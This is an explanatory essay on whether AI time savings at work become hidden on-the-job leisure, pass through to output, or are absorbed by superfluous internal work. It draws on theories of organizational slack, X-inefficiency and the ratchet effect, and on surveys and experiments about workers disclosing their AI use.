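# Whether organizational slack hides or absorbs AI productivity gains inside firms

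## What organizational slack is and where a saved hour can go

Organizational slack is whatever a firm pays for beyond the minimum needed to produce its output and keep its members from leaving, such as spare staff, an easy pace of work or an unexamined travel budget. Economists have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly in the context of factories and banks. AI tools that draft text, write code and summarize documents have extended the argument to office work. Suppose an analyst's weekly sales report used to take four hours and now takes one because an AI model writes the draft. Her employer still pays her for a forty-hour week. She may use up the other three hours by working more slowly, her manager may assign a second report, or she may serve more customers. The firm may also end up paying for fewer hours of analysts' time, in which case the owners gain.

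Economists judge a technology largely by its effect on labour productivity, which is value added per paid hour. Value added is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, so the subscription for an AI tool reduces it. If the tool cuts the time a report takes by three quarters, but the firm's sales and paid hours stay the same, its productivity falls slightly because of the subscription. The economist Tera Allas, in *AI and productivity*, places this loss on the bottom rung of what she calls a "ladder of leakage". Higher up, gains are lost because teams keep their old division of roles, the savings in a department are too scattered to change headcount, and directors leave budgets where they were. She argues that gains reach the next rung only if somebody deliberately moves the time and money to a more valuable use.

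### Slack, X-inefficiency and agency

The standard definition of slack goes back to Richard Cyert and James March, whose *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) described a company as a coalition of people who each need some inducement to stay. Slack is the "disparity between the resources available to the organization" and the payments that hold the coalition together (quoted in Suzuki, *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, 2013). In good years, slack absorbs the surplus and keeps everyone's expectations from rising, and in bad years the firm can draw on it. A tool that frees hours also creates a surplus, so on their reasoning some of the saving should become slack at first and be used when sales fall. Later researchers disagree about whether slack is good for firms. Some, Suzuki reports, see it as a cushion that lets managers try projects a tight budget would rule out. Others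 see it as nice offices and money spent for the managers' own benefit. Studies of slack's effect on innovation have found positive, negative and nonlinear relationships.

Three years after Cyert and March, the Berkeley economist Harvey Leibenstein named a broader gap, X-inefficiency, which is the difference between what a firm produces and what it could produce with the same inputs. *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (Leibenstein, 1966) contrasted it with allocative inefficiency, the loss that occurs when monopoly prices or tariffs steer resources to the wrong uses. Economists usually measured the allocative loss, and it was tiny. One estimate for American monopolies in 1929 was 0.07% of national product. Leibenstein then chose deliberately large numbers, assuming that monopolists produce half of all output, that their prices are 20% too high, and that the elasticity of demand is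 1.5, so that a 20% price rise cuts sales by 30%. The loss is half the price gap times the quantity gap, multiplied by the monopolists' half share of output (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5), which is still only 1.5% of income.

Inside firms he found much larger gaps. Two petroleum refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for years labour productivity in one was nearly double that in the other, until new managers took over the weaker plant and began to improve it quickly with the same workforce. At the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, output per hour rose 2% a year although the owners put in no new capital and kept maintenance to a minimum. Advisers from the International Labour Organization (ILO) rearranged plant layouts, work methods and pay schemes in factories from Burma to Israel and often cut unit costs by more than a quarter. When British manufacturers introduced payment by results,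 output per worker rose by between 43% and 76% in about half the cases. Some plants in India and Pakistan did not keep the ILO's improvements, which bears directly on AI. When ILO staff went back a year or more later, managers had returned to the old methods, even though they knew the new ones were better and had seen them work.

Leibenstein called his evidence spotty. He could not show that these plants were typical, and some cases also involved extra inputs. Much more evidence has accumulated since. Roger Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, counts about 300 studies and puts the average firm about 20% below its frontier, the most its inputs could yield. Frantz is a long-standing advocate of the theory, and most of the studies he describes concern banks. The studies compare firms with the best performers in a sample, or the same firms before and after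 a shock such as deregulation, and seldom test why firms fall short.

Leibenstein's explanation starts from the labour contract. An employer buys a person's time, but custom, supervision and the worker's judgement determine how much effort comes with it. Nobody fully knows the production process, and some inputs, especially good management, are hard to buy on the market. Where competition is weak, people accept higher costs in exchange for less pressure and pleasanter relations at work. Leibenstein also modelled how these higher costs can persist even among many competing firms. Each firm sets its unit cost in response to the industry's average cost in the previous period. The lower that average, the harder the firm looks for savings, though savings get harder to find as costs fall. Costs settle where the average firms choose equals the average they are responding to, which may be above the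 technical minimum. A new technique, such as an AI tool, would lower the unit cost firms choose at any given industry average, and how far costs then fell would depend on how strongly firms responded to one another's cuts.

None of this requires concealment, but the principal–agent problem does involve it, or at least unequal information. A principal, such as an owner or manager, delegates work to an agent, who has their own interests and knowledge. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal (bonding costs), and the "residual loss" that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would suit the principal best. They analysed only owners and top managers, but noted that such costs arise at every level of a firm. In the analyst's case,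 her manager might make her log her time (monitoring), she might volunteer a weekly account of it (bonding), and the firm might still lose part of the three hours (residual loss).

Agency slack is slack that survives because the principal cannot see or contract on what the agent does. *Theory of the Firm* points out that because monitoring costs money, owners may do best to leave some of this slack alone. Budgets can also build it in. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, which models how firms allocate money to projects, defines slack as resources allocated beyond the minimum necessary for the assigned task. It traces slack to members of the firm having different information and objectives. For example, an analyst may know that a report takes an hour while her manager's plan still allows four.

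Her three hours can fit one of these ideas without fitting the others. If neither she nor her manager has noticed that an AI model could write the draft, the firm is X-inefficient, although nobody is hiding anything. If she knows and says nothing, the hours are both agency slack and X-inefficiency. If her manager also knows and lets her have the time because she would otherwise resign, the firm still produces less than it could, but there is no slack by Cyert and March's definition, because the free time is needed to keep her. A spare analyst employed in case of a rush is slack that the firm would want to keep.

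Rent is whatever a worker or owner receives beyond what would keep them in place. It can be money, as when a firm passes part of its extra profit to its workers in higher wages (rent-sharing), but an unchanged salary for a lighter week is also rent. *Natural Monopolies and Rent* (Babilot, Frantz and Green, 1987) treated the X-inefficiency of sheltered utilities as rent.

### Stigler's objection

George Stigler, a leader of the Chicago school of economics, replied to Leibenstein in 1976 that economists did not need his concept. He wrote that a producer is "always at a production frontier", and that one farmer's frontier may be higher than another's because, for instance, he has more technical knowledge. In *Waste*, Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken (2023) reject this argument but explain its next step, in which the economist attributes the shortfall to some input, giving that input's owner a reason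 to use it correctly. Under Stigler's argument, waste is either an error, for which economics had no theory, or a sign that somebody failed to measure an input.

Critics also argued that leisure on the job is not waste. As Sickles and Zelenyuk summarize the argument in *Measurement of Productivity and Efficiency*, a firm produces things it never sells, including its employees' health and ease, so a worker who slows down only changes the mix of output. A rational person also would not choose leisure that was worth less than it cost. Sickles and Zelenyuk answer that this assumes complete information about the price of leisure, and that critics who rule out inefficiency by assertion have not shown that anyone maximizes. Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, accused Stigler of resorting to nonscientific appeals. Data did not settle the dispute. Frantz (2012), in *Letter to the Editor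 from Roger Frantz*, concedes that Leibenstein published no empirical studies of his own, and adds that Stigler offered no evidence against X-inefficiency.

Suppose an hour of the analyst's work costs the firm $40 and is worth that much to it. If she would give up $120 a week in pay to keep the three hours AI saves her, Stigler's side is right about her. AI has made her better off by at least what the hours cost the firm, and the gain is missing from the productivity figures only because they don't count leisure. If she would give up no more than $50, the leisure still benefits her but is inefficient, because she and the owners would both be better off if she worked the three hours for, say, an extra $80 a week. Something must be blocking that deal, most likely that the owners don't know the hours exist.

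*Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* offers a way to measure the difference. The method estimates the share of an organization's total cost that rational behaviour could explain. It requires data on resources, products and prices, preferably from several organizations, and a useful breakdown needs at least two inputs or two outputs. Few firms keep records that good on office work.

### Seven uses of a saved hour

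Saved time is the working hours people no longer need to produce the same output once they use AI. The table lists where a saved hour can go.

| Use of the hour | Effect on measured labour productivity | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|
| More output for customers | Rises, if customers buy it | Owners; customers if prices fall |
| Better quality | Rises only if the price or the statisticians' quality adjustment reflects it | Customers |
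| Fewer paid hours | Rises | Owners; workers too if weekly pay holds |
| On-the-job leisure | None | The worker |
| Internal work (reports, meetings) | None, unless it later improves sales or costs | Whoever asked for it |
| Learning | None now, perhaps a rise later | The worker and the firm |
| Checking | None directly, though it may prevent costly errors | Customers and the firm |

The pass-through share is the fraction of saved time that becomes extra output for customers or fewer paid hours. Leisure counts only if it is taken outside paid hours. If the analyst spends three saved hours a week reading the news at her desk, productivity doesn't change. If the firm instead shortens her contract by three hours and she reads the news at home, productivity rises, although she does the same work and customers receive the same report.

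Saved hours that do not pass through are either hidden or absorbed. A hidden gain is saved time that remains as spare capacity, such as on-the-job leisure, which managers could later turn into output or lower cost. An absorbed gain is saved time that another activity has already used up, so managers can free it only by stopping that activity. Internal reports are a typical example, and some of them will be superfluous work, which adds nothing to what the firm sells or to its ability to produce it. Management researchers use "absorbed slack" differently. As Suzuki describes it, the term means excess cost built into the organization, such as surplus machines and indirect staff, in contrast to uncommitted cash. An idle employee could therefore count as absorbed slack in their sense, even though her free hours are a hidden gain as defined here.

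### A firm of 100 people

Suppose a firm's 100 employees each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 4,000 hours. With AI, they can produce the same output in 3,800 hours, which frees 200. They spend 80 of those hours on leisure at work, 50 on internal reports, 40 on checking and learning, and 30 on extra output. If an extra hour yields as much as an average one, and customers buy the result at the going price, output rises by 30/3,800, or about 0.8%. Paid hours have not changed, so measured productivity also rises by about 0.8%. If all 200 hours had gone into output, the rise would have been 200/3,800, or about 5.3%. The pass-through share is 30/200, or 15%. Multiplying this share by the saved fraction of all hours approximates the 0.8% gain (15% × 5% = 0.75%).

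If the managers instead cut 200 of the 4,000 paid hours and sell the same amount as before, output per paid hour also rises by 200/3,800, or 5.3%. Everyone keeps a job and customers get more when the firm expands, but cutting hours reduces the wage bill by 5% at unchanged hourly pay. Either five full-time jobs disappear or all 100 people lose two hours a week.

In the original split, which produced the 0.8% rise, the 80 hours of leisure are a hidden gain. If a large order arrived and managers moved those hours to customer work, 110 of the 200 saved hours would be producing output, and the total rise since AI arrived would be 2.9%. An economist looking only at the totals might well credit a newer AI model, even though the firm had adopted no new technology. The 50 hours spent on internal reports would not be available for other work until somebody stopped asking for the reports. A second firm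 could have the same 0.8% rise with 130 hours in reports and none in leisure, but it would have much less time to draw on in a rush, at least until its managers agreed on which reports to cancel.

Time spent checking and learning is harder to classify. If all 40 of those hours go to correcting the AI's drafts, and the work would be unusable without the corrections, those hours were never saved. The true saving is then 160 hours, the old output takes 3,840, and the firm could gain at most 160/3,840, about 4.2%. If the 40 hours go to learning to use the tools, the saving may be larger next year. A survey that asks workers how long a task used to take and how long it takes now can easily count both kinds of hour as saved.

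There are four competing views of what happens to the 200 hours. The first is that workers use most of them to make their day easier, and have good reason not to mention it. The second is that managers notice or sense the free time and fill it with reports, meetings and projects of their own. The third, held by people who trust competition and monitoring, is that rivals' prices and closer supervision will force firms to turn the hours into extra output or a smaller payroll. The fourth, more sceptical view is that workers have saved far fewer than 200 hours so far, because they have to check and correct what the tools produce and the tools have affected few of their tasks.

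## The view that workers keep the time AI saves

A worker is usually the first to know that AI has shortened one of her tasks. If she owes her employer a fixed amount of work for a fixed salary, she can finish early and keep the time she saves, but she will probably lose it if her manager finds out. On this view, most of the 200 hours that the firm of 100 people saved go to on-the-job leisure and remain a hidden gain. The argument assumes that workers take up AI on their own initiative, that employers cannot see how long tasks take, and that a worker who reports a saving gets a higher target.

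### What employers can see

Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, call the undisclosed use of AI at work "shadow adoption". They cite a January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg Labour Court that an employer who lets staff use ChatGPT through personal accounts is not monitoring them, as long as the employer does not know who uses ChatGPT, when or how much. Such an employer also has no record from which to work out the time saved.

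When they have nothing to lose by it, workers openly describe hiding the time they save. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, conducted by a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic. One software developer finished a "spike", a short investigation before coding, in 16 minutes, did not tell the employer, and kept the rest of the day for a long weekend. Developers on that team shared their tools with one another but hid them from management. Consultants on fixed-price contracts likewise hid time savings from clients while comparing methods with colleagues.

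The researchers had a language model classify whether each worker accepted or resisted AI making it harder for others to infer things about them. On identity, such as whether a text sounds like its sender, they counted 464 cases of acceptance and 344 of resistance. On labour, such as how much effort or attention a piece of work took, they counted 822 and 50. They suggest one reason for the gap is that clients can run a memo through software that looks for AI-written prose, but no software detects missing effort. The interviewees were recruited from online work platforms and described their own behaviour, so the counts show how readily people accept this kind of concealment, not how many hours it covers.

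Other workers do not volunteer that they use AI. Of the 41 freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and 3 would not disclose it at all. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study of office workers, cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's use.

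However, *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which 72% of American firms said they monitored the speed of work. Such monitoring is a serious objection to the view that workers keep the time AI saves where work passes through software in standard units, such as calls or support tickets, because a manager will notice when the average ticket takes half as long. It matters less for a research brief or a sales plan, because no two are alike and a manager who wants to know how long one should take mostly has to ask the person who wrote it.

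### The ratchet effect

Factory workers faced the same choice long before AI. The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in a shop that paid by the piece, which he described in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952; in French in his *Un sociologue à l'usine*). The men held back output every day. On jobs with a generous rate, they stopped at an agreed ceiling because they expected the company to cut the rate if they earned more. On badly paid jobs, they slowed down and settled for the guaranteed hourly wage.

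Economists call the reason for the ceiling the ratchet effect. Good performance today raises tomorrow's target, so workers have a reason to hold back. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, modelled it with a regulator and a firm, and also mentioned garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. In their model, the firm's cost in each of two periods is a fixed number reflecting its efficiency, minus its manager's effort. The regulator sees only the cost. If it knew the firm's efficiency, it would pay just enough to compensate the manager for the effort, and the firm would earn no rent. So a firm that reveals its efficiency in the first period earns no rent in the second.

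A firm that pretends to be slightly less efficient than it is loses very little in the first period, because it moves only slightly away from its best choice for that period. Halving the pretence cuts this loss to about a quarter but cuts the second-period rent it gains only to about half, so some small pretence is always profitable. Laffont and Tirole proved that when efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period payment scheme gets every type of firm to reveal itself. Gibbons had already proved a similar result for workers in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* (1987). If the employer cannot see how hard the job is or how hard the worker tries, and neither side can commit to its future behaviour, no pay scheme stops the worker from restricting output.

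In one example, an insurance claims handler has a quota of 120 claims a week. Each claim used to take her 20 minutes, which filled her 40 hours. With an AI model that drafts the decision letters, a claim takes 15 minutes and she finishes in 30 hours. She values a free hour at work at $20, so the ten hours are worth $200 a week to her. In that time she could process 40 more claims, worth $10 each to the insurer, or $400 a week. The example covers two 26-week periods. She has the free time throughout the first, then decides whether to tell her manager about it. If she does, the insurer can raise her quota to 160 for the second.

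| Second period | Handler, compared with silence | Insurer, compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | $0 | $0 |
| She discloses for a $1,000 bonus; quota rises to 160 | –$4,200 | +$9,400 |
| She discloses for a $7,000 bonus; quota rises to 160 | +$1,800 | +$3,400 |
| Insurer keeps the quota at 120 and pays $7.50 for each extra claim | +$2,600 | +$2,600 |
| Insurer promises that, then raises the quota to 160 and pays nothing extra | –$5,200 | +$10,400 |

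The higher quota costs her $5,200 (26 weeks at $200), so a $1,000 prize for the best AI idea will not persuade her to report the time she saves. The insurer would gain $10,400 and could afford a large enough bonus. But it does not know how much time she has saved until she tells it, and a flat $7,000 for anyone who reports a saving would also go to people who had saved an hour a week. Her cost also grows with the length of the job, so if the higher quota would last two years, she needs at least $20,800. If the insurer has no more claims to process, it could handle the old volume with a quarter fewer handlers, and she might lose her job.

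The problem disappears if the insurer can commit to keeping the quota at 120 and paying $7.50 for each claim beyond it. She then earns $30 for each hour she would otherwise have spent idle, and both sides gain. In Laffont and Tirole's model, too, a regulator that can commit offers the same scheme in both periods, and ratcheting disappears. The arrangement leaves the efficient party with a rent. By the second week, an insurer that had kept its promise would know that she needed only 15 minutes a claim, and it could keep the whole $400 a week for itself by breaking its word. She works openly because she is confident that it won't.

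Such promises are hard to make believable. Laffont and Tirole point out that contracts are costly to write and that nobody can describe a new technology in advance. Both problems apply to AI tools, which change every few months. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, list ways firms have escaped promises not to cut piece rates, such as putting new workers on the job at a lower rate, moving the old ones elsewhere, or reclassifying the job. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* extends the theory to jobs with no fixed end. It shows that an employer offers everyone the same terms, and never learns which workers are highly productive, when it can offer only short-term contracts, both sides are patient, and it thinks any given worker is unlikely to be highly productive. An employer who assumes that AI saves few of its staff much time would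 be in that position.

The theory has done fairly well in experiments. Cardella and Depew paid students by the piece for a simple task over two periods. One group had a fixed rate, which showed what students could do when they had no reason to hold back. When high individual output in the first period led to a lower rate in the second, students held back a lot. When the cut depended on the whole group's output, they hardly held back, since each could work at full speed and leave the restraint to others. Students held back again when group members could talk beforehand, as the developers who shared their tools and hid them from management could.

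Most of the earlier experiments that Cardella and Depew review agree. In one, workers at a tree-planting firm held back during a trial period that would set their future rate. Another found little ratcheting, but the people playing the employer seldom raised quotas, so the workers had little to fear.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which ratcheting was substantial when workers and firms were tied to each other, but almost vanished when they could compete, whether the market favoured workers or firms. *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect* (Carmichael and MacLeod, 2000) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about new techniques. In its model, piece-rate workers in a competitive industry inevitably keep good ideas to themselves, and only some firms sheltered from competition can win their cooperation. The results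 probably differ because workers take their talent with them when they change jobs, whereas anyone can copy a technique. Much of the time AI saves seems to come more from technique than from talent. If the claims handler got down to 15 minutes with a prompt that any colleague could paste, a rival insurer has no reason to pay her more for it.

Most office workers have no numerical quota, and their target is usually whatever their manager has come to expect. One person Van Nuenen and colleagues interviewed, who had moved from manual work into administration, edited AI-written reports and sometimes added a grammatical error before sending them to coworkers. The interviewee explained that if you always seem perfect, people "start expecting certain standards from you".

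### The Korean survey

Supporters of this view most directly cite a Bank of Korea study, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026). Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers between 19 May and 17 June 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the workforce. Of these workers, 37.4% had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Suh and Oh asked these users how AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each of their main tasks, and how much they now produced, taking their output before AI as 100. Users' working time had fallen by 3.8% on average, or 1.4% across all workers. The correlation between time saved and change in output was close to zero (0.008), and the share of users' time at work that went to leisure had risen by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as on-the-job leisure.

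Suh and Oh explain this with a model in which a worker cares about income, leisure and how fulfilling her tasks are. A tool that makes her faster gives her a reason to work more, because each hour yields more (the substitution effect), and a reason to work less, because she can reach the same result with less effort (the income effect). They argue that the income effect is stronger for salaried workers with a fixed quota, and that these workers are acting rationally. Even without the income effect, a worker whose pay and quota stay the same has no financial reason to work an extra hour. The model has no employer who might raise the quota, so its worker has no reason to hide how much she could do. It explains why the claims handler stops at 120 claims, but the ratchet effect is needed to explain why she doesn't tell her manager she could do 160.

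The survey supports the conclusion less firmly than the near-zero correlation suggests. People are bad at estimating how many minutes a tool saves them, and random error in those estimates pulls the measured relationship toward zero. Suh and Oh also ran a regression controlling for occupation, industry and personal characteristics, in which each additional 1% of time saved went with 0.000% more output. The standard error was 0.162, so the data are compatible with anything up to about 0.3%. If workers turned all their saved time into output, the true figure would be about 1%. The regression would therefore rule out full conversion if workers reported their time savings accurately. But if only 30% of the variation in the reports were real and the rest were random error, a true figure of 1% would show up as about 0.3%, at the edge of that range.

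The wording of the questions creates a second difficulty. Suppose AI makes two clerks equally faster. One does her old work in 10% less time, and the other keeps his hours and produces 11% more. If they answer in terms of their weekly hours on the task, as the wording suggests, she reports a 10% time saving and no extra output, and he reports no time saving and 11% more output. Among people like these, those who save the most time report the smallest rise in output, even though everyone has become more productive. Differences in how much AI helps each worker have the opposite effect, and the two could cancel out. A correlation near zero also doesn't show how much output rose on average, since it would be zero even if every user's output had risen by 5% regardless of time saved.

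Leisure at work rises by less than the time saved. For a user who is at work for 40 hours a week and actively works for 36 of them, saving 3.8% of active time frees about 1.4 hours, and a 1.3-point rise in leisure uses about half an hour of that. In this example, the user keeps a little over a third of the saving as leisure at work. The rest goes to other tasks or shorter days, or reflects errors in the answers. In a Danish survey, most users said they moved saved time to other tasks. Suh and Oh also found that, holding output constant, job satisfaction was about 0.4 points higher on a scale from –5 to 5 for each 10% of time saved. This fits the view that workers keep some of the time as leisure, although people who like AI may overstate both their time savings and their satisfaction.

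Another 36.1% of users reported that their output had fallen, and two in five of these said they were not yet used to the tools. If AI mainly gave people free time, output would hold steady, since someone with a fixed quota would finish it and stop. Some may have worked less and produced less. Others may have left out the AI's contribution when asked about their "individual" output, in which case their answers did not measure everything they produced. About half of users reported time savings close to zero, while a minority saved more than 20%. That minority would have the most saved time to hide, and a survey average shows little about how they used it.

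### What disclosure costs the worker

Yang and colleagues tested how managers judge work when they know AI was used. At a consulting firm, 92 mid-level managers in legal, audit and advisory roles completed the experiment during a training session. Two master's students with consulting experience had written four research briefs for invented clients without AI, then revised each one with an early version of ChatGPT. Managers in one room knew which briefs had been revised with ChatGPT, and managers in another did not. All of them rated the briefs and guessed how many hours each had taken.

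Managers without that information could not tell which versions were AI-assisted. After reading the briefs, 78% thought that AI had contributed to the AI-assisted versions and 73% thought the same of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. They rated the AI-assisted versions 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale. Managers who were told did not rate the AI-assisted versions significantly higher, and they guessed that these had taken about 27% fewer hours. The AI-assisted versions had actually taken longer, because the students had revised finished work. When managers were told that a brief had been written without AI, they still thought 44% of the time that AI had played a part.

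So the managers took the use of AI as evidence of spare time even where there was none. An analyst who expects this has a reason to keep quiet about using AI, whether or not it has saved her any time. The experiment took place at one firm, and the managers judged strangers' work. Because it measured only the managers' judgments, it doesn't show how many analysts stay silent.

Besides a higher workload, workers who use AI can face harsher judgments from others. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an earlier summary of the research, adds a hiring task with real money at stake, in which people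 who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers saw identical code, and those told that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer 9% less competent. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) measured how this fear affects people's work. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations, and offered the best of them a second job at double the pay. The evaluator who chose them saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose reliance on AI was visible switched 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy was 76.4% rather than 79.1%. Telling workers that the evaluator knew of their strong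 track records made no difference. When Almog rehired some of them to judge one another, they treated three extra uses of the AI's advice as slightly worse than one wrong answer, although their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with.

The workers in Almog's study had no quota that could rise, so the ratchet effect cannot explain their behavior. Workers who fear a higher target use AI and hide the hours it saves, while those who fear looking incompetent may use it less and so save less time for themselves or the firm. A promise not to raise targets would address the first group's fear but not the fear of looking incompetent.

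Workers may also hold back what they know for fear of training their replacement. Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 American workers a video about what AI can do at work. For a random half, the video added that employers can train such systems on records of employees' work. Among workers who had useful work information in private messages or in their own AI prompt history, those who saw this version were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. Cullen and colleagues explain this with a two-period model much like the ratchet. What a worker reveals now improves the AI that the firm can use instead of her, which lowers her wage later, so she holds back unless the firm can commit not to use it. The workers only stated what they intended to do, and they were thinking about their jobs and wages, not about a quota.

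Employers who want to end the silence often start with a rule that staff must disclose AI use. Such a rule shows which tool someone used but not how long the work took, and the consulting managers guessed wrongly when they inferred the time from the tool. Yang and colleagues favour mandatory disclosure only if it comes with agreed responsibility for the AI's mistakes and revised pay. Van Nuenen and colleagues expect blanket rules to produce compliant statements while the concealment continues, and want firms to specify which parts of a job a person must do and who may check. Workers also take a risk by staying silent. According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, a summary of its researchers' experiments, admitting to AI use lowers trust, and being found out lowers it further.

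Direct counts of AI use can also be misleading. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant and logged every query. With the assistant, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Yet only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month, which counts against the claim that workers take up AI on their own, unless many were already using other tools outside the firm's logs. The company then required 200 queries a month and fined employees who repeatedly fell short. About 40% of employees tried the tool for the first time over the next two months. Among those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220, and 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

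Management later cut the target to 100, and branches adopted the change at different times, which let Gong and colleagues compare them. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The most likely explanation is that staff had been using work time to fill the quota and went back to selling. The company also tied part of its employees' pay to performance. Judging by the size of the fine, that part averaged a little under 30%. A salesperson there who gains an hour therefore has a reason to use it on customers, which Suh and Oh's salaried worker lacks.

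## The view that managers turn saved time into more internal work

The chief executive's office set the quota that kept salespeople at the Chinese medical-device company typing queries. On this view, managers fill most saved time in a similar way, so most of the 200 hours saved in the firm of 100 people become an absorbed gain. This can happen only if managers want internal work that costs more than it is worth and the people above them don't stop it.

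### Why managers may want more staff and more reports

C. Northcote Parkinson, a British naval historian, gave the best-known account in a satirical 1955 essay in *The Economist*, which began by observing that work expands to fill the time available. His overworked official could share the load with a colleague, but that would create a rival, so he asks for two subordinates instead, each of whom later gets two assistants. Seven people now do what one did, and all are busy drafting, amending and forwarding documents to one another. Parkinson pointed out that between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships in the Royal Navy fell by two thirds, while the number of officials at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, rose by 78%. He did not show that the extra officials were useless, since more complicated ships may have needed more administration.

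Oliver Williamson turned a similar idea into a model in *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964). His managers must earn enough profit to satisfy the owners, but beyond that they can pursue their own goals. They like having staff because a large department brings salary, security and status. Suppose a manager values a dollar spent on staff as much as 30 cents of profit, apart from anything the staff earn for the firm. She will keep hiring until the last dollar spent on staff brings in only 70 cents of revenue. If the owners' minimum profit has been limiting her hiring, a saving from AI lets her hire more people or keep people she no longer needs.

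In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen describes government bureaus whose heads want the largest budget they can get. The politicians who fund a bureau know what its output is worth to them but not what it costs to produce, and the bureau can make them a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a fixed quantity for a fixed sum. The same reasoning applies to a department inside a firm. Suppose a compliance department writes reports for head office at a cost of $500 each. Ten a month are worth $7,500 to head office, twenty are worth $10,000, and any more would add nothing. Ten would leave head office $2,500 better off, but the department offers twenty for $10,000, and head office accepts because it would be no better off refusing. AI then halves the cost of a report. If head office does not find out, the department still delivers twenty for $10,000 and has $5,000 a month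 to spend as it likes. Head office usually has more bargaining power than Niskanen's politicians, since it can audit the department or ask an outside supplier for a price.

Paul Milgrom's 1988 article on "influence activities" describes how employees spend time trying to sway decisions that affect them, such as who gets a promotion or a budget. This can happen even if no manager is trying to build an empire. If two department heads compete for the same $1 million and AI lets each submit a business case three times as long, the money may be divided as before, while the committee has three times as much to read. Milgrom proposed limiting managers' discretion over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the firm, for example by allocating desks or shifts by seniority. The case for such rules is stronger if AI makes lobbying easier.

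### Efficient inefficiency

The economists Stuart Mills and David Spencer apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Efficient Inefficiency* (2025). They use the title phrase for cases where a firm uses technology to speed up a task that it should have dropped. If a team cuts the time it spends on a monthly report that nobody uses from six hours to two, it saves four hours, but it would have saved six by not writing the report.

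Proponents of this view give several reasons why managers create superfluous tasks. Senior managers enjoy the status that extra staff confer. Some care more about control than output, like the managers in a 1998 study of a software company who penalized staff for working at the wrong times or in the wrong way, even though the staff had finished everything asked of them. Junior managers invent work for themselves and their teams to look indispensable.

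Senior managers can't easily find these tasks. To judge whether a weekly report is worth writing, a director has to know who reads it and what they would do without it, and she oversees hundreds of such tasks in several teams. Mills and Spencer draw on Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, in which people with limited information and attention settle for a decision that is good enough. A director deals with the conflicts that threaten her most, such as a strike or a shareholder revolt, and leaves a junior manager's pet project alone. Junior managers know much more about their own teams, but have little reason to volunteer that half of the team's work could stop. Mills and Spencer cite a 2022 study in which junior managers exaggerated how long and how difficult their work was to keep control of their time. Junior managers withhold information as the claims handler does, but they can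 also fill the spare hours with other people's work.

Even a well-run firm will keep a superfluous task if finding and removing it would take more resources than continuing it. This is part of Mills and Spencer's answer to the argument that competitors would drive out firms that do superfluous work.

The best example for this view predates AI. In the 1960s, Simon advised an American diplomatic office that was flooded with telegrams during international crises. The teleprinters could not keep up, so urgent information reached the diplomats late. Managers bought more printers, but the delays continued. Much of what the office printed was of no use to any diplomat, and faster printing gave the diplomats still more to get through. The managers had measured how many pages were printed instead of how soon someone read the pages that mattered.

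Mills and Spencer expect AI to go first into email and meetings, because firms already have the software for both and nobody's job is threatened. They argue that if a summary can replace attending a meeting, the meeting may not have been worth holding. But a meeting can be worth holding even if some people need only a summary. Three people may need to argue a question out while five others need only the result, and a summary saves those five an hour each. However, one project lead interviewed in the study by Van Nuenen and colleagues had noticed coworkers taking less part in meetings because they expected AI notes afterwards. The notes left out tasks assigned in the meeting and listed others that weren't, and when fewer people attend, fewer can correct such errors.

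*Efficient Inefficiency* offers an argument but no new measurements. Mills and Spencer say data are scarce because a firm that could measure its superfluous tasks would probably eliminate them, leaving researchers to depend on anonymous employees and outside consultants, who may be wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a firm that looks efficient may just be hiding its waste well.

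### What cheap reports cost

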